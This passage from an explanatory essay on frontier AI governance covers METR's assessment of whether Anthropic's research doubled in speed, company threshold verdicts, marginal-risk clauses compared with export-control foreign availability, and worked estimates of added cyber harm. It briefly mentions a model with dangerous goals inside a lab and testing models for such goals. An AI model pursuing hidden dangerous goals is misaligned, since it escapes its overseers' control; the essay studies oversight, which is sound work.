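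By August the estimates were close to the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

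METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

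The published calculation uses Anthropic's index. The last column below converts each result into Anthropic's 9× example, assuming that index points rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute:

| Estimate | Pace relative to earlier trend | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 | 65× |
| Same, low end of the 95% range | 1.5 | 27× |
| Same, high end of the 95% range | 2.8 | 470× |
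| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 22× |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81× |

METR suggested that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, and that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

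Some of these figures are above the threshold and some are below it, and METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. AI was already helping researchers by 2025, so a baseline without AI might be slower, which would make the true ratio higher. But the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than the average METR used and would make the ratio lower.

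Outsiders also could not check METR's main reasons. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, a step it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that the case METR found most persuasive is missing, which they would not learn from an ordinary company report. They still have to trust METR's judgement.

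### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

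Training runs are not the only use of computers, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, since otherwise their ideas would wait in a queue. He uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}.$$

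With $E$ fixed, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour ($L$). If $E$ grows as fast as $L$, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much went to experiments.

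The dispute matters less for the threshold than for forecasts. A contribution of 40% could still be "substantial", and if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was arguably an indirect cause of the compute's contribution too. The dispute matters more for forecasts because a speed-up that needs ever more chips is easier to slow down than a self-reinforcing one.

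### Three companies, three verdicts

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, judged on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

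The policy's use of the word "expect" lets the company act before the damage is done, much as Anthropic did with biology when it could no longer rule out a danger. The drawback is that outsiders have to wait to test an expected doubling, whereas they could check an observed one against existing data.

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

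Google's finding is plausible because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI eliminates that work, the researcher works at most $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$ times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by less. But the company's position may already be changing. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

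In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, EconoTimes reported. The three verdicts can't be ranked because one concerns a forecast, one a historical trend, and one the value of an assistant.

### What crossing the line changed

The clearest procedural effect of crossing Anthropic's threshold is on outside review; development does not have to stop. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must submit any heavily redacted risk report that covers it to at least one external reviewer with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic gives the reviewer a nearly complete version and asks for public comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified. METR's work that autumn was already a step towards this kind of review.

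Anthropic also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models systematically for dangerous goals and pursue ambitious security projects. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, including protection against the strongest plausible attackers and controls that would stop even a chief executive from misusing the models. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same level, it would have to delay development until it had a strong safety case. That would be hard to show while OpenAI and Google are so close.

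In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait addresses the feedback loop directly, but it is short compared with the months between model generations.

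### A measure in the developer's hands

A developer could influence almost every part of this measurement. It holds the scores of unreleased models, chooses the tests in its index and decides when a model counts as released. If progress looks too fast, it can attribute the speed to new chips or new staff. It can also revise the definition. Anthropic did so in July, a week before the date of the models that METR later thought might have crossed the threshold.

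Companies' incentives are less clear for automated research than for biological weapons. A company may want to avoid the duties that follow from crossing a threshold, but one preparing to sell shares may also want investors to hear that its research is accelerating. Anthropic's November statement is therefore not simply an admission against interest. METR took no payment for its assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which makes its estimate more credible, but it saw only what the company agreed to show.

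Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish the share of their AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its systems. The compute figures would help settle Tadepalli's objection. The share of work done by AI is a poorer guide to pace, as Google's experience shows, and a company can raise or lower it by changing what it counts as a piece of work.

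### Why control lists have no such entry

Some control list entries use rates, such as the kilograms of ice a freeze-dryer collects in a day, but an inspector can measure that rate on the machine being exported. The pace of AI research is a property of an organisation, and it can be observed only over months and against a baseline that someone has to choose. A threshold based on it would not meet Wassenaar's requirement for a clear and objective specification, and there would be no shipment to license. Wassenaar's annual cycle would also be slow for this purpose, because if research doubled in speed, two years of progress at the normal rate would pass between plenaries.

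Governments can control the inputs instead, as the United States does with chips. Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that limit compute for research. Compute is measurable, but a developer can run experiments and serve customers on the same chips, so a regulator would need the developer's records to tell the two uses apart.

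## Measuring only the harm that a release adds

Export control officials and AI companies both relax a restriction when the people they want to stop can get the same capability from someone else. Officials call this foreign availability, and it is one of the criteria for the Wassenaar list. AI companies use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds beyond what other available models already pose. Under either rule, an item can lose its licence requirement, or a model can lose some of its safeguards, without becoming any less dangerous.

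### Foreign availability in American law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 told the US government to assess foreign availability, and the 2018 law that replaced it keeps the same basic test. The regulations ask four things about an item that the government controls for national security:

- whether the country in question can actually get it;
- whether it comes from a source outside the United States, which may be the country itself;
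- whether its quality is comparable, judged by function, technical approach, performance, service life and ease of maintenance;
- whether the quantity is sufficient, meaning enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little.

An item can pass the quality test but fail the quantity test. Huawei's best AI chips, for example, exceed the American licence threshold, but in 2025 the company could produce far too few to make the control pointless. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security has no duty to run these tests on AI chips, because they cover only national security controls and the official ground for controlling AI chips is regional stability.

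An assessment usually begins when a company or trade association submits evidence, such as a foreign maker's specifications and sales. The Commerce Department decides after consulting other agencies, including the Defense Department. If it finds foreign availability, the control normally ends. The president can keep the control for up to 18 months on national security grounds while American diplomats try to persuade the foreign supplier's government to stop the sales.

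The bureau used the procedure in 2015 for plasma etching machines, which cut fine, straight-sided patterns into silicon wafers. SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment makers, had requested the assessment. The bureau found that China could get comparable machines in sufficient quantity from a Chinese manufacturer, and the control ended that year. In October 2023 the United States introduced new controls on some advanced etching machines as part of its effort to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The two decisions are compatible because a finding of availability applies only to a given level of performance at a given date. But the government took years to control the better machines that came later.

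### OpenAI's and Google's allowances for rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework itself goes slightly further, since it also mentions systems that a rival has developed but not released. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then lower its own safeguards only under three conditions:

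- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this.

The clause changes the safeguards but not the thresholds, so a High model would still count as High. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This is a fair reading because the clause covers Critical models, though the three conditions would still apply.

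OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. The three conditions don't apply to this assessment, so a rival's lax safeguards could influence a decision without any special announcement.

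When OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026, it did not cite a competitor's model as a reason to do less. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework later that month, so the clause may change.

Google DeepMind has a looser rule. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, one more release probably adds little risk. The company may also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends, as long as that security at least matches what other developers apply to similar models. It does not promise to announce such a decision or to stay stricter than those developers.

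Google's list of considerations for releasing models that automate AI research leaves out what other companies' models can do. This makes sense, because a model with dangerous goals inside Google is a problem whatever its competitors do. Other companies' models matter for misuse, since an attacker who cannot misuse one company's model can switch to another's.

### Anthropic's restructuring

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

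The February 2026 version separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if others were lax. It now starts from more modest safeguards and promises stricter ones only if competitors adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. It also dropped the promise, implied in earlier versions, to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

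Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the hardest requirements. RAND, an American research organisation, has described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

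The policy still ties some commitments to what competitors do. In the table, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
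| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies if even one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. The first applies only when Anthropic is clearly in the lead, and the second does not apply when a competitor's safeguards are weak. A leading company should expect to be in roughly this position. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and it delayed training its next model in November, though its policy did not require it to.

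Anthropic sets stricter rules for decisions that rely on marginal risk. If it thinks AI systems like its own are causing a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits the company expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it alone.

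### The argument for moving the line

The case for these rules has five steps:

1. People who cannot get this product can get a comparable one elsewhere.
2. Withholding it therefore protects nobody.
3. Withholding it has costs, such as lost sales, lost benefits to honest users and less influence over how the technology develops.
4. The other suppliers will not agree to hold back too.
5. So the line should move.

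The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which supporters often leave out. If two suppliers could agree on restraint, each one's ability to undo the other's restraint is a reason to negotiate. American law provides 18 months for such diplomacy, and the Wassenaar Arrangement exists largely because no exporting state wants to hold back alone. GovAI accepts Anthropic's account of the problem but argues that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation.

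Many people who can use a chatbot could not download a large open-weight model and run it on rented chips, so withholding the chatbot, or guarding it well, still stops some of them. Either measure does much less against a skilled group with money.

The first step is an empirical claim whose accuracy depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He compared benchmark scores of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with those of the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

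These figures suggest that the first step is false for the newest abilities and mostly true for those more than about half a year old. A leading developer that withholds a dangerous ability therefore mainly delays its spread. The value of that delay depends on the danger. Six months is enough for software companies to find and fix many of the flaws that a new model would exploit, but it is short for developing and distributing a vaccine. The delay could grow if open-weight developers lose access to advanced chips or decide to withhold dangerous abilities themselves.

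### Objections and replies

Any company may cite its laxest competitor. Suppose four developers each block 99% of harmful requests and a fifth blocks 60%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the four could each drop to 61% and still be more protective than the fifth. The requirement to stay stricter does not prevent that drop, though it does prevent a downward spiral, because the fifth cannot cite the others to justify going lower.

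The fall does less harm than it seems if attackers would have gone to the fifth company anyway. Attackers who compare products and can get access to the weakest probably would have, but others will use whichever model they already pay for. If there are many such people, overall risk would rise, so OpenAI's first condition should rule out the change. GovAI worries about a subtler form of the same problem, in which other companies treat Anthropic's rewrite as permission to weaken their own promises without adding the reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced with it.

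A second difficulty is that small additions accumulate. Ten releases that each raise the expected harm by 10% multiply it by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. In an extreme case, measuring only the harm that each release adds can miss all of the damage. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and attackers use them to cause $100 million of damage. If either company had held back, the attackers would have used the other's model and caused the same damage. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk was zero, and neither report includes the $100 million.

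A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, avoids this, but it holds a company responsible for harm it can no longer prevent. Under its policy, Anthropic reports both quantities and promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. Governments then have the total they need to decide whether to regulate the whole industry, while the company bases its own decision on the difference it can make.

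The most practical objection is that a company judging availability for itself has an incentive to find that similar products exist. GovAI says Anthropic's old exception gave the company an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. The American export procedure partly addresses this problem by having the government decide whether the exporter's claim is right. But the Commerce Department also promotes American exports, and agencies can disagree. In 1989, Commerce found that desktop computers of the IBM PC AT class were available abroad and freed them for sale to the Soviet bloc, over the Defense Department's objections.

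An AI company both makes the claim and decides on it, usually with good information about its own model but only public evidence about its rival's safeguards. Public acknowledgement at OpenAI and board approval at Anthropic make a convenient finding more embarrassing, but neither requires an independent comparison. An outside evaluator could make one fairly easily by trying the same attacks on both models. GovAI defends Anthropic by arguing that openly stating a limited commitment is better than keeping a grand one that the company would abandon under pressure. That is a good reason to prefer the new policy to the old one, but it doesn't make the company a neutral judge.

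### Calculating the added harm

Anterola and colleagues try to put a number on what a release adds. For each kind of attack, their model multiplies the number of attempts in a year, $N$, by the chance that an attempt succeeds, $P$, and the harm per success, $h$. The added harm is the result with the AI model minus the result without AI:

$$\Delta H = N_1 P_1 h_1 - N_0 P_0 h_0.$$

They add this up over all kinds of attack and multiply the total by a factor $s$ that depends on how openly the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, lower for restricted access and higher for open weights, which users can copy and strip of safeguards.

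In a hypothetical case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success causes $10 million in harm, so the baseline is $100 million a year. A new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 1.5%, which brings the total to $225 million and the added harm to $125 million. The increase in attempts and the increase in success rate would each have added $50 million alone. The remaining $25 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. If open weights doubled the exposure, with $s = 2$, the added harm would be $250 million.

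In this model, the harm a release adds also depends heavily on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues compare a release with a world without AI, whereas the companies' marginal risk clauses compare it with a world that already has rival models. Suppose a rival's model has already raised the invented case to 1,400 attempts at 1.4%, or $196 million. The new release then adds only $29 million. Both baselines give correct figures, but a company that wants to release its model will prefer the second.

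If no rival has the ability yet but an open-weight model will have it in three months, withholding the new model prevents about a quarter of the $125 million in annual harm, or $31 million. If the gap is six months, withholding it prevents about $63 million.

### The cyber estimate

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from stolen passwords to attacks on national infrastructure, and estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add under different kinds of release:

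| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these results with $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. To keep the harm below that amount, safeguards would have to cut the harmful use of a publicly available model to about 1.5% of what it would otherwise be. The comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while most of the calculated harm comes from many small ones, such as a stolen password, which typically costs its victim $10,000 in the calculation.

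Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of their inputs are assumptions. They chose the costs and success rates of the ten kinds of attack to make the total $500 billion. They also chose the factors for each kind of release without measurements, so their finding that vetted access is safe enough follows from an assumption about how well vetting works. They make strong claims only about public access, for which the added harm stays above $1 billion across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime.

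Even that claim depends on how the estimate treats attackers and defenders. The estimate counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. In the invented case above, this would give 500 attempts at 1.5%, or $75 million, instead of $125 million. If AI also raised the success rates of attacks that criminals already make to those the paper assumes for new ones, the total for public access would be about $164 billion. But the estimate also leaves out AI that helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from the low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

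The calculation also does little to show where a capability threshold should go. By the paper's figures, a model that never completes a full network attack would still add about $49.9 billion in harm, mostly through fraud and simple malware. The total is therefore far above $1 billion on both sides of the paper's proposed line.

That line is instead based on a test, AISI's earlier simulation of a weakly defended network, which takes 32 steps to get from entry to full control. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 in the later of two evaluations. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The proposed rule would have set a fixed limit on how much text a model could process in each attempt, and required stronger safeguards for both models once their success rates were distinguishable from zero.

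Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to keep a single lucky run from deciding the result. But with the standard interval they chose, one success is always enough. For 1 success in 10 attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would meet the requirement about 40% of the time in 10 attempts and 92% of the time in 50. A single success proves that the model can do the task, so this is a defensible minimum standard, but it works only if everyone runs the same number of attempts.

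The leading models have since beaten AISI's much harder simulation, so the proposed line would now be most useful for models behind the frontier, including open-weight ones.

### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues found no defensible figure for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm a successful one does. For cybercrime, police reports, company surveys and simulated networks provide some evidence about each of these three quantities, so researchers can correct a bad estimate.

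Evaluators could split an attack into stages and ask experts to estimate the chance of success at each. AI has helped most with the stages that depend on information, while the hardest stages depend on materials and practical skill. One difficult stage can limit the whole attack, but an attacker may have several ways to complete it. If three independent ways each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 5.9%. An estimate that considers only the most obvious way would understate the danger, and experts disagree about how many realistic alternatives there are.

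Anterola and colleagues found no test that covered the whole process, still had room for better scores and had also been checked by more than one organisation. Anthropic's trials with human participants came closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

They therefore describe what a future threshold might look like. It would apply if expert estimates implied that a model had raised the chance of a successful attack by some agreed factor, such as two, with most of the increase at the hardest stages. Those estimates do not yet exist. They were right to leave the number out, because a figure based on guesses about all three quantities would have looked as solid as the cyber estimate with even less evidence to support it.

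### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to use such uncertain estimates in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a direct limit on acceptable harm. For example, it might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, but they are much harder to check. The three recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding about a model.

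In the invented case, suppose society will accept $50 million of added harm a year, so that the total may rise from $100 million to $150 million. If attempts stay at 1,000, the success rate may rise from 1% to 1.5%. Testers could then look for the test result that corresponds to 1.5% and make it the capability threshold. But if the model also attracts new attackers and attempts rise to 1,500, harm reaches $150 million even at the old success rate, and any increase in that rate would exceed the limit. Tests of the model cannot measure how many people will try, so someone has to estimate that separately and leave a margin for error.

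Anterola and colleagues likewise present their cyber line as a guide for companies setting capability thresholds, not as a rule for deciding on releases. Anyone setting a limit on added harm also has to decide whether it applies to each model or to the whole industry. If ten companies each release a model that adds $900 million of harm, every model stays below a $1 billion limit, but together they add $9 billion.

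This is one reason to prefer Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds. A company can estimate what its own model adds, but it has no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear or how to divide that risk among competitors. The existing frameworks mostly do not address this question. OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but does not state what probability would be low enough.
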